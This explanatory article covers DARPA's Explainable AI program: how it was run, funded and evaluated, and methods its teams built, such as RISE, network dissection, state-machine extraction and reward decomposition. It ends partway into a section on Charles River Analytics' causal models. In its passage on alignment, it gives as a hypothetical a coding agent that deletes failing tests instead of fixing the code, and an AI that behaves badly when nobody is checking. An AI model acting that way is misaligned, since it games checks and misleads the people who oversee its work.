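# DARPA's explainable and trustworthy AI programs: what they delivered and what they missed

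## How does DARPA run a research program, and what did it ask of explainable AI?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, which now uses the name Department of War. The government founded the agency in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and its funding contributed to the internet, stealth aircraft and GPS. Since 2017 it has run a series of programs on AI that people can understand and rightly trust. The first, Explainable AI (XAI), ran from 2017 to 2021 and closely followed the agency's usual pattern for research programs.

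DARPA has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it had just over 200 government employees, about 100 of them program managers, and a budget of roughly $3 billion a year. Other organizations, which DARPA calls performers, do nearly all of the research under contract. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62% of the work by value and universities 18%.

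### Program managers and the eight questions

A DARPA program manager designs a program, picks its teams and can cut them. Managers generally stay three to five years, and about a quarter leave each year. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with their counterparts at the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, who mostly inherit existing programs and choose projects by peer review rankings. DARPA managers start new programs and may skip peer review altogether. Their office director and the agency director must both agree before a project starts or stops, but the manager's judgment counts for far more than it would elsewhere in government.

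In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of a public interview at the Washington think tank, DARPA official Matt Turek said that "everyone is on a clock at DARPA" and that ideas there come from the bottom up. Turek himself took over the Explainable AI program in 2019 from David Gunning, who had created it, and ran its second half. A four-year program lasts about as long as one manager's stay, so a handover in the middle is not unusual. Staff also leave after a program ends, and DARPA warns readers in *Our Research*, its archive of past programs, that the people who ran them "may no longer be available to answer questions about their work".

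Before any of this can start, the manager has to persuade the agency's leadership. DARPA uses a standard list of questions for the purpose, which George Heilmeier wrote; Heilmeier ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. In plain words, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* comes to this:

1. What is the goal, without any jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in the approach, and why should it work?
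4. Who cares, and what would change if it succeeded?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it worked?

Some managers run small pilots before proposing a full program. In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, one former manager describes running a couple on AI for scientific modeling before convincing the agency to take on a full program on the subject.

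In the progress briefing *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) used the question about goals as a slide title and answered it with a picture of a cat. Today's system only labels the picture "cat", with a probability of 0.93, whereas a future system would add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and would point to a part of the image that supports the label. The question about exams was harder to answer because researchers had no agreed test for an explanation. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA conceded that measuring the effectiveness of explanations was "a research challenge in its own right".

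### From the call to the handover

DARPA began planning the program in 2015 and spent about a year surveying researchers and weighing strategies. It published its call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement, on August 10, 2016, and briefed potential bidders the next day. Full proposals were due on November 1, and work began in May 2017. In the briefing slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told bidders to expect eight to twelve developer teams, each receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA picked eleven. It wanted "revolutionary advances" and ruled out research that would mainly make small improvements to existing practice.

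DARPA divides a program's work into technical areas, each assigned to different teams, and Explainable AI had two. In Technical Area 1, eleven teams each had to build a machine learning model and an interface that explained the model to a user. According to Gunning's slides, DARPA required each of these teams to include a machine learning group and a human-computer interaction group, on the theory that neither field would get far alone. Technical Area 2 went to a single team of psychologists and cognitive scientists. The government kept evaluation in-house and assigned it to the Naval Research Laboratory, the Navy's research center, so on paper the developers would not design the final evaluation of their own systems.

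DARPA programs usually run in phases, often with a go/no-go review between them. The manager sets milestones before the start, compares each team's progress with them at the review, and decides whether to keep funding the team. Funds from a weak project can then go to a stronger one. The call for Explainable AI appears less strict. DARPA asked every bidder to plan a single four-year base effort covering both phases, and the milestones it listed were dates for demonstrations and deliveries, with no score that a team had to reach to stay in the program. The manager kept the general power to cut a team. The call also specified a detailed schedule of six program reviews, at least one DARPA visit to each team per year, and monthly reports.

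The last stage is transition, DARPA's word for handing a result to a military service, agency or company that will go on using it. Turek described a couple of routes in the CSIS interview. DARPA's Media Forensics program, which worked on detecting manipulated images and video, passed its algorithms to the Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's AI office. A company can also turn the research into a product and sell it back to the military. Turek thought this was sometimes the most efficient route, since the company then has its own reasons to maintain the product. The Explainable AI call made only modest provisions for transition. DARPA told performers to budget for two extra trips to Washington in the program's last two years, for possible demonstrations and transition talks, and to deliver their software at the end as libraries and toolkits, preferably open source.

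### What the program asked for

Early AI programs reasoned by logic over symbols that a person could more or less read, so a printout of the steps could serve as an explanation, though often a poor one, because users wanted more than a summary of the inner workings. These systems were expensive to build and broke easily outside the laboratory. Machine learning worked much better, but a trained neural network stores what it has learned as millions of numbers with no evident meaning. By 2015, deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, had produced striking results for three years, and the Defense Department expected to depend on such systems without being able to find out the reasons for their outputs.

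DARPA therefore asked for machine learning techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Two years into the program, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that the agency defined an explainable system as one that can present its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and give the user an idea of how it will behave in the future. The last two requirements require much more of an explanation than the first, because they concern the system as a whole rather than a single decision. Gunning and Aha also wrote that DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it cared about what people would understand and wanted the psychology of explanation to be part of the work.

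DARPA intended the explanations for people who used AI systems in their work, not for engineers looking for faults inside the network. One example in the call is an intelligence analyst who gets recommendations from a system that sifts large amounts of data, and who needs to know why it flagged an activity before spending time on it. Another is a test operator of a new autonomous vehicle, who has to decide how to use it on later missions. Gunning reduced these users' needs to six questions for the machine: why it did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. DARPA labeled error correction "extra credit" in its evaluation plan because most machine learning of the time offered no way to do it.

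The analyst and the operator represented the program's two challenge areas, the kinds of problem on which teams would demonstrate their work. In data analytics, a model learns from labeled examples to pick out events of interest in a mix of video, images, text and other data. Such models raise many false alarms, and their accuracy drifts as the world changes, so the analyst has to decide which items to pursue. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle or robot learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. After a mission, the operator reviews what the machine did and why, and decides which future tasks to delegate to it. DARPA wanted explanations of the machine's higher-level choices, such as where it went and what it did first, and had little interest in explanations of its motor control.

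The call sketched three strategies for getting an explainable model, and DARPA was open to others.

*Deep explanation* keeps the deep network but alters or adds to it so that it produces something a person can follow. A team might choose the training data or the layers so that individual parts of the network represent recognizable things. It might also train a second network to write explanations, much as other networks write image captions. These explanations may not identify the features the first network used, which affects how much a user should believe them.

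*Interpretable models* replace the deep network with something simpler or more structured. One example is a Bayesian rule list, a chain of if-then rules with a probability attached to each, which is short enough for a doctor to read in full. Researchers had already used one to predict strokes.

*Model induction* leaves the original model unchanged and treats it as a black box. The method changes the input in many small ways, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published a well-known example in 2016. The method works on almost any model, but the user sees an approximation built to explain the model.

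DARPA funded all three because it assumed that the most accurate techniques were the least explainable, and it wanted future developers to have choices at every point along that line. Three of the eleven teams worked on both challenge areas, three on autonomy alone and five on data analytics alone. Gunning listed their plans in November 2017:

| Lead organization | Challenge area | Planned route to an explanation |
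|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | both | extra networks that explain a deep network, and modular networks with a readable structure |
| Charles River Analytics | both | experiments on a trained model to find its causes and effects, presented as a narrative |
| UCLA | both | deep networks combined with graphs and logic, with explanations at three levels |
| Oregon State University | autonomy | pictures and sentences for test pilots who must accept or reject a system |
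| PARC | autonomy | a model of human thinking as a layer between the network and the user's display |
| Carnegie Mellon University | autonomy | new reinforcement learning methods with explanation as a design goal |
| SRI International | data analytics | visual evidence for an answer, plus a justification in words |
| Raytheon BBN | data analytics | labels for a network's neurons, and arguments for and against an answer |
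| UT Dallas | data analytics | probabilistic logic models that users can explore and correct |
| Texas A&M University | data analytics | a simple model that mimics a deep one |
| Rutgers University | data analytics | a selection of examples that teaches the user how the model classifies |

The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, with partners that included Michigan Technological University. DARPA wanted the team to summarize existing theories of explanation within a year. After two years, it wanted a computational model, software that could predict how well a given explanation would work on people. This was ambitious because the field's theories were mostly verbal.

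### How the evaluators planned to test explanations

In Phase 1, which lasted 18 months, each team demonstrated its system on a problem of its own choosing. In Phase 2, planned for 30 months, the teams were to work on common problems set by the Naval Research Laboratory so that their results could be compared. The first formal evaluations took place in the fall of 2018.

The call proposed tests at three levels of effort. Developers would run automatic checks as often as they liked, test explanations with online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk perhaps once a month, and bring people in for more complex tasks once a year. By 2019, Gunning and Aha had rejected the idea that software could grade explanations. They wrote that automatic grading would be convenient, but that an explanation is effective only if it helps a person, so the program needed psychological experiments.

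These experiments would compare four conditions. Some participants would use the explainable system with its explanations, some would use it with the explanations switched off, and some would get only part of each explanation. A control group would use the best available non-explainable system. The design is sensible because switching the explanations off shows what they contribute, and the control group shows whether the team gave up accuracy to get them.

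The evaluators used the psychology team's account of how explanations affect users to decide what to measure. In that account, an explanation changes the user's idea of how the system works, a better understanding helps the user perform the task, and the user eventually trusts the system about as much as it deserves. Each of these steps can be tested, and most of the later programs' vocabulary comes from this account.

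An *explanation* is anything a system shows a user to account for its output, such as a highlighted region of an image, a diagram or a sentence. One of Gunning's slides shows a network identifying a bird as a downy woodpecker, with a sentence explaining that the bird has black and white plumage and a red spot on its head.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports what caused the output. The woodpecker sentence is faithful if the red spot and the plumage moved the network toward its answer. If the network had instead learned to associate woodpeckers with tree bark, the sentence would still be true of the bird, and a user would find it just as convincing, but it would be false about the network. DARPA planned to measure explanations by user satisfaction, mental model, task performance, trust and correctability, but not by faithfulness. The call even invited techniques that would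 "rationalize" plausible accounts of a system's reasoning. A test of mental models or task performance might catch an unfaithful explanation indirectly, when it leads a user to a wrong prediction, but a satisfaction rating probably would not.

A *mental model* is the user's idea of how a system works. Evaluators test it by asking the user to predict what the system will do next. If an operator has watched a drone on several missions and correctly predicts that it will turn back in high wind, the operator's mental model is good on that point, regardless of what the operator thinks of the explanations.

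*Appropriate trust* means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose an analyst receives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are correct. Ideally, the analyst accepts those 90 and rejects the other ten. Accepting all 100 would show too much trust, and rejecting half of the correct ones would show too little. An explanation that makes the analyst more willing to accept every recommendation increases trust without making it more appropriate. DARPA's documents do not always distinguish between increasing trust and making it appropriate. The call refers to appropriate trust throughout, but in its budget request to Congress the agency wrote that developers, users and senior leaders had to "feel confident enough to deploy and use" AI systems. An explanation could give them that confidence even if it were misplaced.

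The later programs use the term *alignment*, which has two easily confused meanings. In the program In the Moment, it means how closely an AI's choices match those of one chosen person on questions where experts disagree. For example, two experienced medics might differ over whether to first treat the most badly wounded soldier or the one most likely to survive. An AI aligned to one of them picks the patient that medic would pick. More generally, alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend, including when the systems are capable and unsupervised. A coding agent is misaligned in this sense if it is asked to fix a program and deletes the failing tests instead. An AI that is aligned in the first sense may not be aligned in the second, since it could match a medic's answers on every test question and still behave badly when nobody is checking.

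### What it cost

DARPA reports its spending by program in the justification books it sends to Congress each year. The February 2018 book and the following year's, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), give these figures for Explainable AI, in millions of dollars. A US fiscal year starts in the October before the calendar year it is named for.

| Fiscal year | Book of February 2018 | Book of March 2019 |
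|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.090 | |
| 2018 | 18.446 (planned) | 17.446 |
| 2019 | 22.000 (requested) | 18.830 |
| 2020 | | 26.050 (requested) |

The latest figures for the first three years add up to about $47 million, and the 2020 request would bring the total to $73 million. The program was small for DARPA, at well under 1% of the agency's annual budget. An even split of the 2018 money among the twelve teams would have given each about $1.5 million, within the range Gunning had announced to bidders, though some of the money presumably went to evaluation. DARPA classed the program as applied research, meaning work toward a recognized and specific need, as opposed to basic research with no application in mind.

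One DARPA program can give rise to another early on. In the 2018 book, DARPA described a new program, Assured Autonomy, as an outgrowth of Explainable AI, whose teams were still some months away from their first formal evaluation. Assured Autonomy was about guaranteeing the safety of autonomous systems that learn, and DARPA planned to spend $14.7 million on it that year.

### The programs by date

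- **2017–2021:** Explainable AI, on machine learning systems that explain their decisions to the people who use them.
- **2022 (announced):** In the Moment, on AI that makes medical triage decisions according to a chosen person's values.
- **2024 (announced):** ASIMOV, on ways to score the ethics of autonomous weapons.
- **2026:** AI Forge, the newest program in the line.

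## What methods did the explainable AI teams build, and how do they work?

The teams' methods differ mainly in what they explain. Some explain a single decision, such as why a network labeled a photograph "sheep". Others explain how a whole model works, such as what its internal parts respond to or whether a game-playing program uses its memory. Seven methods from five of the eleven teams cover most of this range.

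| Method | Team | Question |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | UC Berkeley (Boston University) | Which parts of this image raised the model's score? |
| Network and GAN dissection | Raytheon BBN (MIT) | What does each unit of the network respond to, and what happens without it? |
| State-machine extraction | Oregon State | How does a game player use its memory and the screen? |
| Reward decomposition | Oregon State | Which expected gains and losses decided this move? |
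| Bayesian teaching | Rutgers | Which examples would teach a user how the model classifies? |
| Causal models from experiments | Charles River Analytics | How would the output change without a given concept? |
| Explained and advisable driving | UC Berkeley | Why did the car do that, and how can a person change it? |

### RISE: hiding parts of an image

A saliency map is a heat map of how much each part of an input affected a model's output. Most methods for making one need access to the network's internals, usually its gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) described a method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. They worked at Boston University, a partner on the Berkeley team, and they say the DARPA program partly funded their work.

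RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. It works as follows:

1. Draw a coarse grid, 7 by 7 cells in the experiments, and switch each cell on or off at random.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blur the borders between cells, and crop it at a random offset. The result is a mask that darkens some regions and leaves others visible.
3. Apply the mask to the image, run the model, and record its score for the label in question.
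4. Repeat this thousands of times. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for a deeper one.
5. Average the masks, giving each a weight equal to the score it produced.

The grid is coarse for two reasons. Hiding pixels one by one can make a network's score jump erratically, and there are far too many possible pixel masks to sample well. In symbols, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

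$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot E[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $I$ is the image, $N$ is the number of masks, $M_i(\lambda)$ is how visible the pixel is under mask $i$, $f(I \odot M_i)$ is the model's score for the masked image, and $E[M]$ is a pixel's average visibility. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a plainer reading: if the masks are strictly on or off, a pixel's importance is the model's average score over all the masks that leave that pixel visible.

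Suppose a photograph has four regions: a sheep's head, its body, some grass and the sky. Six masks each leave two regions visible, and the model gives these (invented) scores:

| Visible regions | Score for "sheep" |
|---|---|
| head, body | 0.8 |
| head, grass | 0.5 |
| head, sky | 0.5 |
| body, grass | 0.2 |
| body, sky | 0.2 |
| grass, sky | 0.0 |

Each region appears in three masks. The head's importance is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.6 and the body's is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4. Grass and sky each get (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.0) / 3, or about 0.23. The model doesn't use the grass, but the grass still scores above zero because some masks that show it also show the head or the body, so only the differences between regions' scores are meaningful.

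In one of the paper's real examples, a network wrongly detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" had its highest values on the one black sheep, and the authors suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed a way to test whether a map is faithful, which DARPA's list of measures lacked. Researchers had usually compared saliency maps with boxes that people drew around objects. But a network may have learned to recognize cars partly by the road, and this comparison would penalize a map for correctly highlighting the road. Their *deletion* test removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the network's score. A faster fall gives a lower number, which is better. Their *insertion* test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so higher is better. They compared RISE with Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based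 method, and LIME, the 2016 black-box method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. On the deeper network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. On insertion it scored 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. These margins are modest, and the tests probably favor RISE a little, since they hide and reveal pixels much as RISE does.

A RISE map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the sheep's head is highlighted, the network may be responding to its shape, its color or the texture of the wool. The method is slow because it runs the model thousands of times for one picture, and the maps can be noisy, especially when objects differ in size. Masked pictures are also unlike anything in the training data. The RISE paper warns that a classifier might mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. Researchers still use the method,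 and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detection, presents it as a technique for any vision model.

### The sanity checks of 2018

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular methods can produce saliency maps that look convincing but have little to do with the model. The researchers worked at Google Brain and UC Berkeley, and they list no DARPA funding in their acknowledgments.

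They ran two tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and redrew the saliency map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large image classifier. They also tried randomizing each layer on its own. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal when the weights are randomized.

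In the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorize, so it does no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. They gave the example of a set of CT scans whose diagnoses are randomly reassigned. If the explanations stay the same, they had nothing to do with the diagnoses.

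| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | sensitivity of the score to each pixel | passed |
| Grad-CAM | gradients at the last convolutional layer | passed |
| Guided backpropagation | gradients, with negative values set to zero on the way back | failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | failed |
| Gradient times input | gradients multiplied by the image | mixed |
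| Integrated gradients | gradients summed over scaled copies of the image, then multiplied by it | mixed |

In the weight test, the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still highlighted plausible parts of the image. The maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, changed substantially, as did the plain gradients.

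The mixed results depend on how one compares the maps. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomized many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Both methods with mixed results multiply gradients by the image, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are noise. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which uses no model or training data, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. A person judging by eye could therefore mistake an outline of the image for an explanation of the network's reasoning.

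These results did not discredit every saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues tested only methods that use gradients, not RISE or LIME, which work by altering the input. RISE builds its maps entirely from the model's outputs, so randomizing the weights would presumably change the maps. Grad-CAM, which the Raytheon BBN team used according to Gunning and Aha, passed. But passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map may still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

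Later work was less critical of guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. It used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test, because its maps looked different from those of a random network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to models that locate and name objects. The weight test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to its own new image classifier, and the maps changed considerably, as they should.

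### Network dissection: naming the parts and switching them off

Dissection tries to show what a network is responding to, a question RISE leaves open. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method in April 2017, a month before the DARPA program began, and its acknowledgments do not mention the program. The program's name first appears in the extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), and then in the later papers. DARPA therefore funded the method's development but not its invention. The researchers were mainly at MIT, a partner on the Raytheon BBN team.

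The method applies to convolutional networks, whose layers contain *units*. Each unit is a small filter that responds more strongly to some places in an image than to others. Dissection labels a unit in four steps:

1. Collect images in which every pixel already has labels for what it shows, such as objects, parts of objects, materials and colors.
2. Run the images through the network and record how strongly the unit responds at each location.
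3. Keep only the strongest responses, the top 0.5% in the 2017 paper, and enlarge the resulting regions to the size of the image.
4. Measure how well these regions overlap with each concept, and give the unit the name of the best match.

The measure of overlap is called intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the unit is strongly active and the concept is present}}{\text{area where at least one of these is true}}$$

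If a unit's strong responses cover 300 pixels, lamps cover 500, and the two overlap on 200, then together they cover 600 pixels and the score is 200 / 600, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, a lenient threshold.

A unit with a low score can still be useful. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that classifies scenes into 365 types. One of its units had an overlap score of only 0.09 for airplanes, yet on a separate set of images it could tell airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The network had no airplane labels and developed this detector while learning to recognize scenes such as runways and hangars.

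With hundreds of units and more than a thousand concepts, some matches could have occurred by chance. The 2017 paper tested this by rotating a layer mathematically, so that each new unit was a blend of all the old ones. The rotated layer contained the same information but had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors, so the individual units were more interpretable than arbitrary mixtures of them. Later research on mechanistic interpretability, which explains networks through their internal parts, returned to the same issue.

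A matching label still shows only correlation. To test cause, the 2020 paper forced units to output zero and measured what the network could no longer do. The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units, it fell to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the other 492 units instead left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%. Across all 365 scene types, removing the top 20 units for a scene reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average. This is much stronger evidence than a heat map offers, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

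### GAN dissection

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, extended the method to networks that make pictures. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns random numbers into realistic images and learns by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from fake ones. Here the units act before the picture exists, so a researcher can switch them and see what appears or vanishes. The paper, which credits the DARPA program, measures the causal effect of a set of units $U$ on a concept $c$ as

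$$\delta_{U \to c} = E[s_c(x_i)] - E[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $x_i$ is the image with the units forced on, $x_a$ is the image with them forced off, and $s_c$ measures how much of the concept is present. The average runs over many images and locations.

In the 2020 paper, switching off 20 tree units in a GAN that generated images of churches removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images. The network filled in the walls and windows behind the missing trees. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, in matching styles, but almost never to trees or the sky. In 2018 the researchers could not explain how the later layers suppressed doors in those places.

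The 2018 paper also used dissection to repair images. In about ten minutes, a person could find 20 units, out of 512, that caused ugly distortions. Switching them off reduced the images' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units instead gave 43.17. Human raters found the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time.

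Dissection can name only concepts that are labeled in its data. One unit in a GAN that drew living rooms reliably responded to the white bars above and below a widescreen picture, but it got no confident label because the data had none for such bars. Finding one unit for a concept also doesn't mean finding every unit for that concept. The 2020 paper identified a window unit in a GAN that drew kitchens, but the network often drew windows without activating it. In images of conference rooms, the 2018 researchers could erase most people and curtains by switching off units, but switching off the table and chair units only made the tables and chairs smaller or sparser.

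By 2025 researchers were applying the same idea to other parts of a network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) offers a common framework, with its own sanity checks, for evaluating explanations of single neurons, directions that combine many neurons, and features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a layer's activity into components, in the hope that each has one meaning. GAN dissection still appears in surveys such as *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025).

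### State machines: how a game player uses its memory

AI systems that play games need a different kind of explanation, because a move may depend on what happened many steps earlier. A recurrent network stores its memory of earlier steps as a list of numbers. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted such networks into small state machines in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. A state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, each tied to an action, and its rules determine which state follows. The researchers did the work at Oregon State, one of the program's teams, and credit a DARPA contract without naming the program.

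The team first recorded a trained player's memory and its processed view of the screen during many games. Next they trained two small networks to compress these records into codes made up only of −1, 0 and +1, and to rebuild the original records from the codes. They inserted these networks into the player so that all its information had to pass through the codes, and retrained it briefly if it played worse. Finally, they listed every code that occurred and which codes followed it, and used a standard algorithm to merge logically equivalent states.

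On artificial tasks with a known correct machine, the method recovered that machine exactly in 11 of 12 settings. On the Atari game Pong, it reduced a machine of 373 states to three, one for each action. The reduced machine used ten codes for the screen and had a perfect score of 21. Each screen code led to the same action whatever had come before, so the player did not seem to need its memory. In Bowling and Freeway, the machine had only one screen code, which meant that the player was ignoring the screen. The Freeway player moved up at every step.

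Compression can also lose important behavior. On Breakout, the original network scored 773 and the best extracted machine scored 423. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine never did. That moment was rare in the recordings, so the compressing networks reproduced it badly. Anyone who used the machine to understand the network would have missed a behavior that accounted for nearly half the network's score.

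Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the merging step combined moments of a game that a person would regard as quite different, so the smallest machine was often hard to interpret. They went back to the large machines and looked for *decision points*, where the next state depended on the screen. Then they deleted all but one branch at each point and checked whether the score fell.

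In all seven Atari games, the player did not need to see the screen. One machine for Space Invaders had 102 decision points and still scored 1,820 after pruning removed them all. These versions of the games were deterministic, meaning the same moves always produced the same results, so a fixed sequence of moves was enough. In 2018 the Pong player had seemed to rely on the screen rather than memory, yet a pruned version played just as well from memory alone. Pruning shows only that the player did not need the screen, and the original network may still have responded to it. In Lunar Lander, a control task, most of the decision points survived pruning, with 184 of 195 left in one machine.

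Their result is also relevant to saliency maps for game-playing agents. Danesh and colleagues warned that the intuitions people form from such maps "can be highly misleading". For example, if a map highlights the ball in Pong, a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent is tracking it, but that may be wrong.

### Reward decomposition: splitting a prediction into named parts

Oregon State's other method explains one move at a time. A reinforcement learning agent usually predicts a single number for each possible action, called its Q-value: the total reward it expects from then on. The number ranks the actions but gives no reasons. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the reward into named types before training begins. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out, the agent's prediction then splits in the same way:

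$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a) \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $c$ is a type of reward. To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, one takes the difference between the two actions' predictions for each type of reward. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this a reward difference explanation.

The Oregon State researchers tried the method in a simple strategy game of their own, in which a tank must choose which of four quadrants to attack. Suppose the agent attacks a weak tower and leaves a strong one alone, and its predictions are these (the numbers are invented):

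| Type of reward | Attack the weak tower | Attack the strong tower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging the enemy | 30 | 55 | −25 |
| Destroying the enemy | 70 | 20 | +50 |
| Damage to its own tank | −15 | −40 | +25 |
| Damage to friendly buildings | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| **Total** | **80** | **35** | **+45** |

The agent attacks the weak tower because it expects 80 points from doing so and 35 from the alternative. That choice has two advantages and two disadvantages, and the disadvantages add up to 30 points. A *minimal sufficient explanation* gives only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here one advantage is enough, because the agent expects 50 more points from destroying the weak tower.

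This explanation can claim to be unusually faithful because the agent makes its choice by adding up the numbers in the table. However, it does not show why the network expects 70 points from destroying the weak tower, or whether that prediction is realistic. Someone must also divide the reward into meaningful types in advance, which is easy in a game with a points system and harder when the only reward is winning or losing.

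Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a 124-person study that compared such reward bars with saliency maps in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*. Researchers are still working on reward decomposition, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several groups that combine it with other kinds of explanation.

### Bayesian teaching: choosing the right examples

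People often explain a category by giving examples, and the Rutgers team applied this to machine learning. According to Gunning and Aha, the team planned to explain whole models, parts of a model the user picks, and examples the user submits.

The method treats the user as a learner who holds several hypotheses about the model and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It favors the examples that would leave this learner most confident in the correct hypothesis:

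$$P(\text{examples} \mid \text{model's rule}) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(\text{model's rule} \mid \text{examples})$$

The network that associates woodpeckers with tree bark might label any bird on bark "woodpecker". Suppose a user gives a probability of 0.8 to the network going by plumage and 0.2 to it going by bark. Seeing a woodpecker on bark labeled "woodpecker" wouldn't change these probabilities, because both hypotheses predict that label equally well. Seeing a nuthatch on bark with the same label would change them. If the user thinks the nuthatch would get this label with probability 0.9 if the network goes by bark and 0.1 if it goes by plumage, the probability of bark rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.69, so the method would show the user the nuthatch.

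The approach suits users who know the subject but not machine learning, since they need only look at pictures. Its weak point is the imaginary learner, because the method may pick misleading examples if real users start from other hypotheses or draw other conclusions from the same pictures. The examples also don't explain how the network works internally. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four examples from a thousand, so in practice a program has to approximate the search.

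*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a related method for language models trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. To explain why a model gave an answer, the method finds the human comparisons in the training data that best account for the answer's high predicted reward. If no single comparison is close enough, it uses a weighted combination of several. Unlike Bayesian teaching, it selects examples by their mathematical closeness to the answer and does not model what the reader will conclude from them.

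### Charles River's causal models

The company Charles River Analytics, working with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University, explained networks by experiment. Its system, Causal Models to Explain Learning (CAMEL), starts from concepts that a user names. According to Gunning and Aha, it probes the network to discover how it represents each concept internally. It then runs the network repeatedly, with the concepts systematically included or removed, and builds a causal model from the results. In the usual notation, the effect of a concept $c$ on an output $y$ is

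$$P(y \mid do(c = 1)) - P(y \mid do(c = 0))$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the concept on purpose and does not merely wait for cases in which it happens to be present or absent.

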